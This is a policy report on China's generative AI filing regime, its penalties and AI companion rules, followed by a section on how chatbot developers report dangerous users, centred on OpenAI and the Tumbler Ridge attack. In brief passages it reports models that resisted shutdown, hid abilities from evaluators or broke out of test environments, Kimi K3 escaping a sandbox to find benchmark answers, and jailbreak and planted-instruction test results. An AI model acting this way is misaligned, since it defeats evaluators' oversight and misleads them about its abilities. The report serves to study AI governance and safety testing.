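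The 90% mark applies to the whole sample, not to each type of risk. If a bank of 2,000 questions had 50 on terrorism, a random sample of 1,000 would include about 25 of them. A model could therefore give unacceptable answers to every sampled question on four subjects of that size, about 100 in all, and still just pass if all its other answers were acceptable.

The refusal test narrows this gap for the first two groups of risks. If a bank of 500 questions has the minimum of 20 on terrorism, a sample of 300 would include about 12 of them. A model can fail to refuse up to 15 questions and still pass, so it could answer every question on one subject, but probably not every question on two.

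The provider can also prepare its model for the test. The standard suggests training a model on a bank of risky questions and then retesting it, and does not bar those questions from the final assessment. A provider may assess the model itself or, under the 2024 document, hire an outside agency. Even then, the provider chooses the assessor, as the factories in Gujarat did before the trial.

The 2025 standard gives providers more discretion over users than the 2024 document did. The earlier text called for measures such as suspending users who entered illegal or unhealthy information three times in a row or five times in one day. The 2025 standard lets each provider set its own limit, as long as it announces the rule.

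The 2024 document also told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to its possible use for malware and biological or chemical weapons. The 2025 standard leaves this passage out, and its list of 31 risk types doesn't name these dangers. Chinese providers can therefore meet the standard without running the dangerous-capability tests that make up much of a Western safety framework.

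CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, questions how far regulators can enforce the standard's stricter measures, given the fierce competition and how quickly Chinese companies release models.

### From self-assessment to a filing number

Suppose the company retrains its chatbot, passes the assessment and wants to launch the service from Beijing. It writes a report that gives a result and supporting evidence for each requirement. Under the 2024 document, the company's legal representative, the head of the whole assessment and the head of its legal part must all sign an in-house report. Their signatures make it harder for senior managers to claim later that they didn't know about a problem.

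If the company falls short of a requirement, it can explain why in the report and describe how it will comply. The overall conclusion is then that it "partially" meets the requirements. This at least gives an honest company a way to disclose where it falls short.

The company then files its algorithm with the central CAC and its generative AI service with the provincial regulator, in this case Beijing's (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026, in *Cybersecurity 2026*). The provincial office reviews the service's application first, and the service then completes its filing at the central CAC. For services that fall under Article 17, filing works much more like a licence than a simple notification.

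After that, the company must display the model's name and filing number prominently or on the product's details page, according to 千龙网's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026), a notice on a Beijing news site. It must also keep monitoring the service and reassess the model after an important update. A business that only builds an app on a model another company has filed can register with the local office, which is a lighter procedure.

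Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, was among seven AI services running on the phone itself that completed filing in July 2026. By November, it had completed a further filing that added tablets and laptops, the business news outlet Yicai (第一财经) reported in *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). The second filing was needed because the new devices counted as new uses.

For services of this kind, the 2025 standard requires the user's device to contain a security module that checks what the model generates against a keyword list and keeps safety logs. The module must be able to upload the logs when the device is online or let someone export them locally. It also downloads new keywords regularly.

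China's registry of generative AI services has grown quickly. *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025) gives the early totals, and *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (MLex, 2026) gives the totals for the end of 2025. Later totals are in Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*, 第一财经's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and the CAC's own notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (国家网信办, 2026).

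| Date | Services filed | Apps registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | – |
| December 2024 | 302 | – |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

About a quarter of the filed services come from Beijing. The growth in filings shows that the process has not closed the market to newcomers, but it is little help in judging how demanding the review is. The totals cover only services that passed, so outsiders cannot calculate how many services officials rejected or sent back for more work. The public can see a model's name and number but not its test results.

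### Fines and closures

The Interim Measures leave most penalties to other laws. Where those laws have no suitable penalty, regulators can warn a provider, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious, and they can refer crimes for prosecution.

On 1 January 2026, amendments to the Cybersecurity Law raised the maximum fine for ordinary network operators that neglect their security duties from 100,000 yuan (about $14,300) to 2 million yuan, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). Operators of critical infrastructure can now be fined up to 10 million yuan in the most serious cases.

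AI providers have more reason to worry about Article 69 of the amended law, which covers failures to stop, delete, record and report illegal content. Latham & Watkins describes its three levels.

| Case | Fine for the company | Further measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50,000 to 500,000 yuan | Warning, public notice or order to correct |
| Serious, or the company refuses to correct the problem | 500,000 to 2 million yuan | Suspension, closure or loss of licence |
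| Particularly serious | 2 million to 10 million yuan | Suspension, closure or loss of licence |

At the top level, regulators can also fine the staff directly responsible up to 1 million yuan. The law does not define "serious" here, which gives regulators a lot of discretion. Latham & Watkins expects only operators of critical infrastructure to face the highest fines in practice. But the firm bases this on the law's example of a particularly serious security failure, which is a breakdown of critical infrastructure. Article 69 has no such example.

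Even 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) is a small sum for a large technology company. Suspension or closure of a service is the greater threat because the provider loses the income from it. Regulators can also reduce or waive a fine if a company confesses to a violation that regulators did not know about, helps the investigation or quickly corrects a minor fault. This gives a provider some reason to report violations it might otherwise hide for the reasons Coglianese and Lazer describe.

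### Labels and ethics committees

Regulators have added duties since the 2023 Measures. Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the metadata labels and warn people about content that appears to be synthetic. A separate standard, GB 45438-2025, sets out the labelling method and is mandatory, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards.

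New ethics review rules followed in spring 2026. They apply to companies, universities, research institutes and medical institutions that do AI research and development in China, so they cover some work that the Interim Measures exempt. According to another Han Kun commentary (汉坤, 2026), an organisation's own committee does the first review and reports every year to a national platform. The committee must include people with technical, ethical and legal backgrounds.

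Outside experts must then review three kinds of project:

- systems combining people and machines that strongly affect emotions or health
- models that can steer public opinion
- highly autonomous systems that make decisions where safety is at stake

A service that has already completed its filing can skip the expert review if the filing included an ethics review. The extra work may therefore be modest for most public chatbots.

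### AI companions

The newest rules, in force since 15 July 2026, cover AI companions. These are services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes the main duties.

A provider must assess its service and send a report to the provincial regulator before launching a companion or adding companion features to an existing product. It must do so again after a major technical change, when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, or if the service may threaten national security or the public interest. Even small services must therefore report at launch, and the user thresholds add a further check on large ones. Provincial officials review the reports in writing every year. App stores must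 confirm that a companion app has completed its assessment and filing before they list it.

Providers may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other companion services. If a user shows signs of dependence, the provider must display reminders that the content comes from AI, and a notice after every two hours of continuous use. If it detects suicidal intent or another threat to life, it must intervene and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. In these cases, the provider has to monitor what users write, though for their own protection rather than to catch offenders.

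The penalties are light. If no other law sets a penalty, a provider that refuses to correct a violation may have to stop the service and pay a fine of up to 100,000 yuan. The maximum fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if the violation endangers people's lives or health and causes harm.

Other duties are harder to check. Providers must not cater excessively to users or induce emotional dependence in ways that damage their real relationships. 郭 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*, quotes law school dean Chen Liang, who expects the rules to push companies away from maximising the time people spend with an AI companion. But a regulator cannot easily tell warmth from excessive catering. SESEC, commenting on the draft rules, expected national standards to follow with more precise thresholds.

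The scope of the rules may cause more difficulty. They exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants and educational tools, as long as these do not involve continuing emotional interaction. The commentator Zhang Ying objects in *从“功能漂移”到“成本倒逼”* (张, 2026) that people can also become dependent on a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, so drawing the line by type of service may not work. A regulator could decide that a work assistant has become a companion in practice, but the provider makes that judgment first and avoids the extra duties if it calls its product an assistant. Of the 133 services that completed filing in September and October 2026, the CAC identified only one as a companion.

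## Has China's approach made models safer?

The filing test mainly measures whether a chatbot avoids forbidden content, so any effect of the regime should appear there first, and it does, most clearly on political questions asked in Chinese. Chinese models do much worse in independent tests of resistance to deliberate misuse, and China has few binding rules on catastrophic risk.

### Political questions

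CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Department of Commerce, measures how often a model's answers match the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. In November 2025 it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot. The model's answers in Chinese matched about 26% of the talking points, compared with 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. In Chinese, the model was about as censored as DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested.

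The filing test could explain this gap between languages, because it applies to services for the public in mainland China. But the gap could also come from training data, because websites there have been deleting banned content for more than two decades and models learn from what remains. A model could therefore pick up official positions without any effort by its developer.

Refusals are better evidence, since a model is less likely to have learned them from ordinary web pages. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) compares how models from several countries respond to questions about political figures. Models from Chinese companies refused more questions about Chinese figures than about figures from other regions. The pattern by language was less consistent, with Claude and GPT models refusing more often in Chinese, and DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refusing most often in Arabic.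 In some apparent refusals, the model only said it did not know the person, so the counts somewhat overstate deliberate censorship.

Counting refusals can also miss many unhelpful answers. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) changes only the political subject of a request, which helps isolate the subject's effect. Models that did not help usually refused openly in English but often deflected in Chinese, for example by sending the user to official channels or hedging until the answer was of little use. Deflections made up 23% of the answers to political requests in Chinese and 2% in English. China's standard may encourage deflection, because it caps refusals of legitimate questions at 5% and a model that deflects has arguably answered, though this is a guess.

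The same study has some evidence of over-blocking, in that models can also refuse requests that don't involve organising people. Its researchers asked four Chinese models to label how likely various items were to lead to collective action, in 1,824 calls. One model tended to refuse. The other three labelled political criticism with little potential to mobilise people as non-mobilising 95.2% of the time, so when a model refuses to help with such criticism, it probably has not mistaken it for a call to protest.

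Together, these studies are the best evidence that China's delegated duties change how models behave, but a change in behavior does not necessarily make anyone safer. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that key parts of the Chinese state's idea of AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". A model that deflects a request for help with a complaint against an official does not make the user safer. However, the filing test also covers discrimination, privacy and incitement to terrorism, and a model that handles those better is safer in the ordinary sense. The political studies do not measure how models handle these topics.

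### Resistance to misuse

A model can pass a test on ordinary questions and still fail when someone deliberately tries to get around its safeguards. In September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones, from OpenAI and Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording requests to get around a model's safety training, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that CAISI had planted in material they came across during a task.

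CAISI is part of the US government, which treats China as a rival in AI. The announcement of these results quotes the Secretary of Commerce saying that "American AI dominates". That is a reason to look for confirmation from someone with different interests.

Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, provides some evidence. Its monitoring report for the third quarter of 2025, summarised in *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, covers models from 15 developers worldwide. Only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80 on tests of safeguards. Every Chinese family fell short, but so did Google's, so Chinese regulation cannot fully explain the gap.

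Chinese state researchers have found weaknesses too. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated institute, tested 15 code-writing models from Zhipu (also called Z.ai), DeepSeek and Qwen and rated two as high risk, according to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues' *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2026). One of its concerns was how often people without expertise could get complete attack code. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* summarises what appear to be the same tests more harshly, reporting that most of the models lacked sufficient safeguards against such misuse.

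In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a newer Moonshot model. They found that it was well behind the best American models at carrying out simulated cyberattacks, but that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting them (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the results cannot be used to compare the safeguards of Kimi K3 and the American models.

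Just Security's *Test Standardize Restrict Chinese AI* reports that Kimi K3 was also the first Chinese model to get a separate assessment from the UK institute, which has existed since 2023. The article calls American government testing of Chinese models "slow and sporadic". There have been few tests, mostly of well-known models from a handful of companies, so we know very little about the rest of the 1,245 services that had completed filing by the end of October.

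Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that Concordia's risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. Concordia monitors foreign models as well as Chinese ones, so neither trend is evidence for or against China's rules.

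Wang Zhiwei, a division head at a technical centre under the central cyberspace authorities, told the state broadcaster in 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that regular professional testing was urgently needed. He wanted it to cover safety guardrails and include checks for contaminated training data and for backdoors in open-source components. China's regime, which is built on pre-launch assessment, still lacked such testing three years after the Interim Measures took effect.

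### Who has a plan for catastrophic risk?

Almost no Chinese developer has published a safety framework of the kind Anthropic measures itself against. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 companies that have, including South Korea's Naver and G42 in the United Arab Emirates, but none from China. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) also reports finding no public framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

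At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI developers from several countries, including some from China, committed to publishing such frameworks. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. Within China, 17 companies signed safety commitments in December 2024, promising to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. The July 2025 version called for signatories to do more about misuse in "frontier fields". Five new companies signed it, but DeepSeek did not.

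The main exception is the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute that published a framework with Concordia AI in July 2025. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the framework sets "yellow lines", which are early warnings that call for stronger protection, and "red lines", which can lead a developer to restrict further development or release. One red line concerns making it easier to acquire harmful biological agents. The laboratory also publishes test results. In February 2026, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the laboratory's assessment of five kinds of risk, including cyber offence and persuasion. The laboratory offers its framework as an example for commercial developers, but they don't have to follow it.

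Developers may do safety work that they do not publish. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks, but has not released the results. If so, it has done some of the work a framework would require, though outsiders cannot check it.

### What official guidance asks

Chinese authorities have been writing about catastrophic risk for some time. In September 2025, TC260, the standards committee behind the filing test, and the national computer emergency response team published version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework. The framework lists the spread of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and the loss of human control over AI as risks, and it makes preventing loss of control a principle of governance. It recommends grading risks by where a system is used, how widely it is used and how capable it is. But it is not binding and doesn't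 require a developer to set a threshold at which it would stop.

Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes this as a deliberate choice by the CAC, which did not hurry to issue more binding law after its rules on generative AI and has used TC260's yearly updates to keep its influence. Other official texts from the same period contained just as little on extreme risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes that the revised Cybersecurity Law's new clause on AI created no legal requirements, and that TC260's guidelines for AI emergencies mention frontier risks only briefly. A state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term.

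TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published in September, is more specific. It describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from evaluators or broke out of test environments into real systems. It also warns that people can remove an open model's safeguards, and that the developer cannot then repair every copy. The new version has an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents.

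This version is also voluntary, but companies may not feel free to ignore it. Wen Yuheng, a law professor quoted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), calls it a yardstick that regulators can use to assess companies. A provider that needs the CAC's approval for its next model has reason to take it seriously.

So far, that pressure doesn't seem to have changed priorities much. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), based on a visit to the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, reported that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority of their own. Contacts close to the regulators said "safety" meant security and control of information. Developers found the existing rules burdensome, and several argued that American limits on computing power leave them with less for safety testing. These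 are impressions from conversations at one conference, and companies that want more chips have an interest in making the argument about computing power.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot seemed to act more like a company with a safety framework. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data and from the exercises used in later training. According to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026), the company said it did not want a freely downloadable model to push hacking ability beyond what AI could already do.

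Moonshot also reported results for a similar version trained without the cuts, which allows a rough estimate of their effect. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, that version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81.0%, so the share of failed tasks doubled from 9.5% to 19%. But the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*), so the cuts removed only about a sixth of the gain over Kimi K3. DeepSeek reported a score of 85.7% for its open model V4.1-Flash, so K3.1 Pro did not set a new high for open models on this test.

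Removing the training material makes more sense for an open model than adding a filter, because users can strip out a filter once they have the weights. They could also teach the model some of the missing skills, but that takes data and computing power.

No binding rule seems to have required any of this. The filing standard does not name malware among its 31 risks. A week earlier, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools for finding vulnerabilities, but the proposal was still open for public comment. In August, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) found growing support for requiring security reviews of the strongest open models, but no legislation. The commerce ministry had already called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models.

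Moonshot may have been acting early on rules it expected. It also had other reasons to act. In July the White House accused it of using banned Nvidia chips, and in August Kimi K3 drew scrutiny for escaping a test sandbox to look up a benchmark's answers online. The company may also have thought the release too dangerous without the cuts. Whatever its reasons, Moonshot changed a product, which is the first sign of safety work, but it was not yet required to do so. The case is better evidence of what a company will do when regulation seems near than of the effect of China's current rules.

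### Enforcement by campaign

Once a service has its filing number, enforcement is less regular. Concordia AI's 2025 report on AI safety in China, quoted in *Local detours on a narrow path*, describes "campaign-style enforcement" by the CAC and the Ministry of Science and Technology. In a campaign, regulators concentrate on one problem for a limited time. The report calls the results "selective and uneven".

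Campaigns follow mandates from the state or the Party, so a provider has the most to fear on subjects that leaders have just prioritized, even if another danger is growing faster. This can bring quick results on those subjects, but a provider that expects attention to move on has less reason to keep up the work. The American factories that Short and Toffel studied kept their promises more often when regulators watched them closely.

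More regular checks may be coming. A researcher at the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies told the state broadcaster that Framework 3.0 combines a company's self-assessment with third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. For now, some outside testing is voluntary, so a company that expects to do badly can avoid it. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) describes a programme in which companies register to have their models tested, and CAICT issues certificates and publicises the results.

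### Real work, aimed at speech

Supporters of the Chinese approach can point to the power to withhold approval. A company that fails its assessment cannot launch, which is a stronger threat than a small fine after the fact. The threat also comes while the company can still retrain the model. The political studies suggest that companies respond. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) reports that outside reviewers commended several practices that Chinese rules require, and it cites binding duties to label content and report incidents.

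Critics reply that companies work on whatever the state inspects, and that the state mostly inspects speech. This view fits fairly well with the grades in the *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI.

| Company | Current harms | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | C+ | B- | D+ |
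| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D- | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | C- | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | C- | F | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D- | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud score close to OpenAI on current harms and ahead of Meta and xAI, but all three Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, fail on risk assessment. The index gives little credit for work that a company keeps private, so the failing grade may be too harsh on DeepSeek in particular. DeepSeek's D- on current harms also suggests that Chinese rules don't reliably produce decent results even in the areas they cover.

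The two views are compatible. Requiring approval before launch seems to be a powerful tool, and China has used it mainly to regulate content. The critics describe the results so far more accurately, but the supporters may be right about what the same requirement could achieve if regulators applied it beyond content. Zhang and colleagues propose roughly this change, with regulators building on existing assessments to require tests for catastrophic risks and make frontier developers maintain safety frameworks.

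Checking claims about dangerous capabilities would probably be harder than the existing test suggests. Officials can check a company's claims about forbidden content by typing questions into the public chatbot, and users can do the same and complain. To check a claim that a model cannot help someone make a weapon, officials would need specialists, computing power and access to the model without its filters. They would also need some assurance that the model was not hiding its abilities during the test, a problem that Framework 3.0 describes.

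## What happens when developers must police their users?

Chinese law requires AI providers to act against users who break the law and to report them. American developers do similar work, but mostly by choice and under rules they wrote themselves. That work came under scrutiny in February 2026, after a ChatGPT user killed eight people in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI had banned her about eight months before the killings but had not told the police.

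### From an automated flag to the police

A developer's usage policy prohibits certain uses of its models, such as planning an attack or running a scam. Nobody could read every conversation with a chatbot that has hundreds of millions of users, so enforcement starts with classifiers, programs that score text for signs of a violation. The model may also refuse the request. If the signs are serious enough, the system passes the account to human reviewers, who can dismiss the flag, warn the user, or restrict or ban the account. They can also refer the case to the police.

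The bar for referring a user to police is higher than the bar for a ban. OpenAI explained in August 2025 that it might refer a case if its reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. It did not refer users who seemed likely to harm only themselves, out of respect for their privacy. A higher bar makes some sense, because a company can quickly reverse a mistaken ban, while a mistaken referral can bring armed officers to someone's home. But after a ban, the company can no longer monitor the account, and if it bans a dangerous person without telling anyone, it protects little beyond its own service.

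Developers describe some of this work in threat reports. In its October 2025 report, OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 40 networks of accounts since February 2024, including some run by scammers, hackers and covert propagandists. The company chooses which cases to describe, so these reports are weak evidence of how often it bans the wrong person or misses a dangerous one.

### What OpenAI knew about the Tumbler Ridge attacker

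Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, carried out the attack on 10 February 2026 and then killed herself. Five of her victims were students at the local secondary school. OpenAI's automated system had flagged her account in June 2025. According to CIPPIC, a Canadian law clinic that works on technology policy, the flagged conversations described scenarios involving gun violence.

OpenAI's reviewers had to decide whether she had broken the usage policy and whether to tell the police. They banned her account. The company later confirmed that staff had considered a police referral and decided against it (CP24, 2026). Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a page by an American law firm, relays a Wall Street Journal report that roughly a dozen employees reviewed the account and that some wanted to contact the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided not to. OpenAI's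 policy at the time required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" for a referral.

The ban did not keep her off ChatGPT. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company has a system for spotting banned users who return. But OpenAI found her second account only after her name became public.

We can't know whether a referral would have prevented the attack. Police had already visited the family's home over mental-health concerns and had once seized guns there, which they later returned. A report from OpenAI might have changed how they saw the case, or they might just have filed it.

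Five federal politicians, including the ministers for AI and public safety, met OpenAI two weeks after the attack and asked for concrete changes. O'Leary's letter followed two days later. At the ministers' request, OpenAI promised a direct point of contact for the Canadian police. It also promised to get better at detecting banned users who return and to review its classifiers' thresholds periodically. OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible, because a user may never mention the target, means and timing of an attack to a chatbot. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025.

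The new criteria change OpenAI's decision rule, which is a sign of safety work. But OpenAI began revising its criteria several months before the letter, so neither the attack nor the ministers can have prompted the first revision. The point of contact is a clearer case of official pressure working, though no statute required one.

British Columbia went further, suing OpenAI in California in September for failing to warn the police. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that the lawsuit also accuses the company of not delivering the reforms it had promised. According to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026), the province's privacy commissioner asked in February for OpenAI's policies and its chatbot's interactions with the attacker, but OpenAI did not comply. The commissioner opened an investigation in June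 and in September ordered the company to produce the documents. By the end of October, OpenAI had asked a court to review the order.

OpenAI may have good legal grounds, but the public still knows about the June 2025 decision mainly from the company and leaks. The officials also want different things. The province faults OpenAI for keeping a user's conversations from the police, while the commissioner is examining whether it used personal information appropriately, including whether the chatbot's responses could influence behaviour.

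### Why most flags would be false

The flagged account stands out in hindsight, but a reviewer in June 2025 saw it among all the other flags. Based on simple arithmetic, most such flags probably point to harmless people.

In an example with invented numbers, a chatbot has 100 million users, and 1 in 100,000 of them is planning violence. A classifier catches 99% of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, which would be impressive for such a difficult judgment. Human reviewers then check every flag, keeping 90% of the correct ones and 5% of the false ones.

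| | Planning violence | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 | 99,999,000 |
| Flagged by the classifier | 990 | about 100,000 |
| Kept by the reviewers | 891 | about 5,000 |

The share of the classifier's flags that are correct is:

*990 ÷ (990 + 99,999) ≈ 1%*

The classifier wrongly flags only one in a thousand harmless users, but harmless users outnumber planners 100,000 to 1. For half of its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about 1 in 100,000 harmless users, which is about the same as the share of users who are planners.

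Human review helps a lot and is affordable. At ten minutes per flag, the reviewers would need about 17,000 hours, which is a year's work for eight or nine people. But only 15% of the cases they kept would be real. The example also overstates how well the classifier would work, since some people who plan violence never mention it to a chatbot, and some novelists describe violence in detail.

A law that made companies report every automated flag would therefore send the police reports on about 100 harmless people for each real planner. If the duty applied only after human review, the police would still get nearly 6,000 reports, about 5,000 of them mistaken. Those mistakes could be tolerable if officers begin by checking their own records, but much less so if they begin with a raid.

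States require banks to report suspected money laundering. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), the economist Előd Takáts modelled what happens when a state raises the fines for failing to report. In his model, banks protect themselves by reporting more transactions, including ones they barely suspect, which makes each report less informative to the authorities. An AI company would have the same incentive to over-report if it faced a large fine for missing an attacker and none for a false report.

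### What the law requires and what it leaves to choice

The EU has the broadest duty to report. Article 18 of its Digital Services Act (DSA), the main EU law on online services, applies to hosting services, which store information for their users. Under the text reproduced in Prighter's *Notification of suspicions of criminal offences*, a provider must promptly inform the authorities if it becomes aware of information "giving rise to a suspicion" of a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The crime may be past, ongoing or likely. The official explanation, reproduced in Prighter's *Recital 56*, adds that the circumstances known to the provider must reasonably justify the suspicion, and it cites EU laws on human trafficking, child sexual abuse and terrorism for examples.

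Article 18 does not require the danger to be imminent, so its threshold is lower than the one OpenAI applied in June 2025. If a company's reviewers had disagreed about a European case in the way the Wall Street Journal described, the company would have struggled to argue that it suspected nothing. It might have argued instead that it was not a hosting service, a question that is less settled for chatbots than for social networks.

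Companies are also unsure what Article 18 requires of the services it clearly covers. The European Commission's *Factual Summary Report on the targeted consultation on the notification of suspicions* describes a consultation, held from November 2025 to January 2026, on basic questions such as which crimes count and which country's authorities should be notified. BSA (2026), a lobby group for the software companies that would do the reporting, asked for clearer triggers and pointed out that providers often have little context for what they see. BSA has an interest in the outcome, but the arithmetic above supports its argument.

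Article 23 of the DSA requires online platforms to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, for a reasonable period and after a warning. The platform must consider how often the user posted such content, how serious it was and, where possible, what the user intended. The duty covers services that spread content to the public, so it fits a social network much better than a private conversation with a chatbot.

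US federal law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearinghouse. OpenAI made about 75,000 such reports in the first half of 2025, up from fewer than 1,000 a year earlier, though user growth and new image features probably explain part of the increase. Federal law does not require services to report planned violence, but it lets them disclose a user's messages to the authorities if they believe in good faith that there is an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. British Columbia's lawsuit may show whether state courts will hold a company responsible if it makes the wrong choice.

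Canada's government introduced a bill in June 2026 that falls between the two. The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) would create a Digital Safety Commission, which must issue guidelines on when a service "should notify" the national police. The suggested threshold is "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This is low, but the bill contains no outright duty to notify. Chatbot companies would have to disclose their referral criteria, "if any", and how many referrals they made. British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill, although it fell short of what the province wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

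| Rule | Trigger | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 18 | Suspicion of a crime that threatens life or safety | Inform the authorities promptly |
| DSA, Article 23 | Frequent posting of manifestly illegal content | Warn the user, then suspend the account for a time |
| US federal law | Apparent child sexual abuse material | Report it |
| US federal law | Emergency involving danger of death or serious injury | Nothing, but it may disclose |
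| Canada's Bill C-34 | Risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person | Disclose its criteria and number of referrals, and take account of guidelines |

The Canadian bill was still in committee in December 2026. In *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, Geist (2026) counts 50 key decisions that the bill leaves for later, 31 of them to a commission that does not exist yet. Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, supports a legal duty on platforms to act responsibly but thinks the bill needs a lot of work.

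None of these laws makes companies search all their users' conversations for signs of violence, partly for constitutional reasons. If the American government ordered such a search, courts could treat the company as the government's agent and exclude what it found from a trial. *Bill C-34* (2026), a Department of Justice Canada statement on the bill's effect on constitutional rights, lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights involved.

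But a duty that begins when the company becomes aware of a danger gives it a reason not to look for dangers. Coglianese and Lazer described this problem with their example of the firm that prefers not to do a study. OpenAI would not have faced a decision in June 2025 if it had not been running a classifier for violence.

### Over-removal, privacy and appeals

Germany provides the best-known evidence on whether such duties make companies remove too much. Its 2017 Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) required large social networks to delete manifestly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint, with fines of up to €50 million. Critics predicted that platforms would delete any post that might be illegal.

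The platforms' own reports for the first half of 2018 do not fit the simplest version of that prediction. YouTube removed 27% of the items people complained about, Facebook 21% and Twitter 11%. But we can't tell from these figures how many of the removed posts were legal, and platforms also deleted many posts under their own rules. In a 2024 report, the think tank The Future of Free Speech examined deleted comments from selected Facebook pages and YouTube channels, and judged about 99% of the German ones to be legal. In Sweden, which had no equivalent law, it was about 95%. So platforms delete a lot of legal speech, but most of those deletions probably have little to do with NetzDG.

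The law also seems to have reduced hate crimes against refugees. The economists Rafael Jiménez Durán, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz compared parts of Germany where people used far-right social media more or less heavily, and found that these crimes fell by 1% for each standard deviation of additional use. The effect is small, but studies of content rules rarely find any measured fall in harm.

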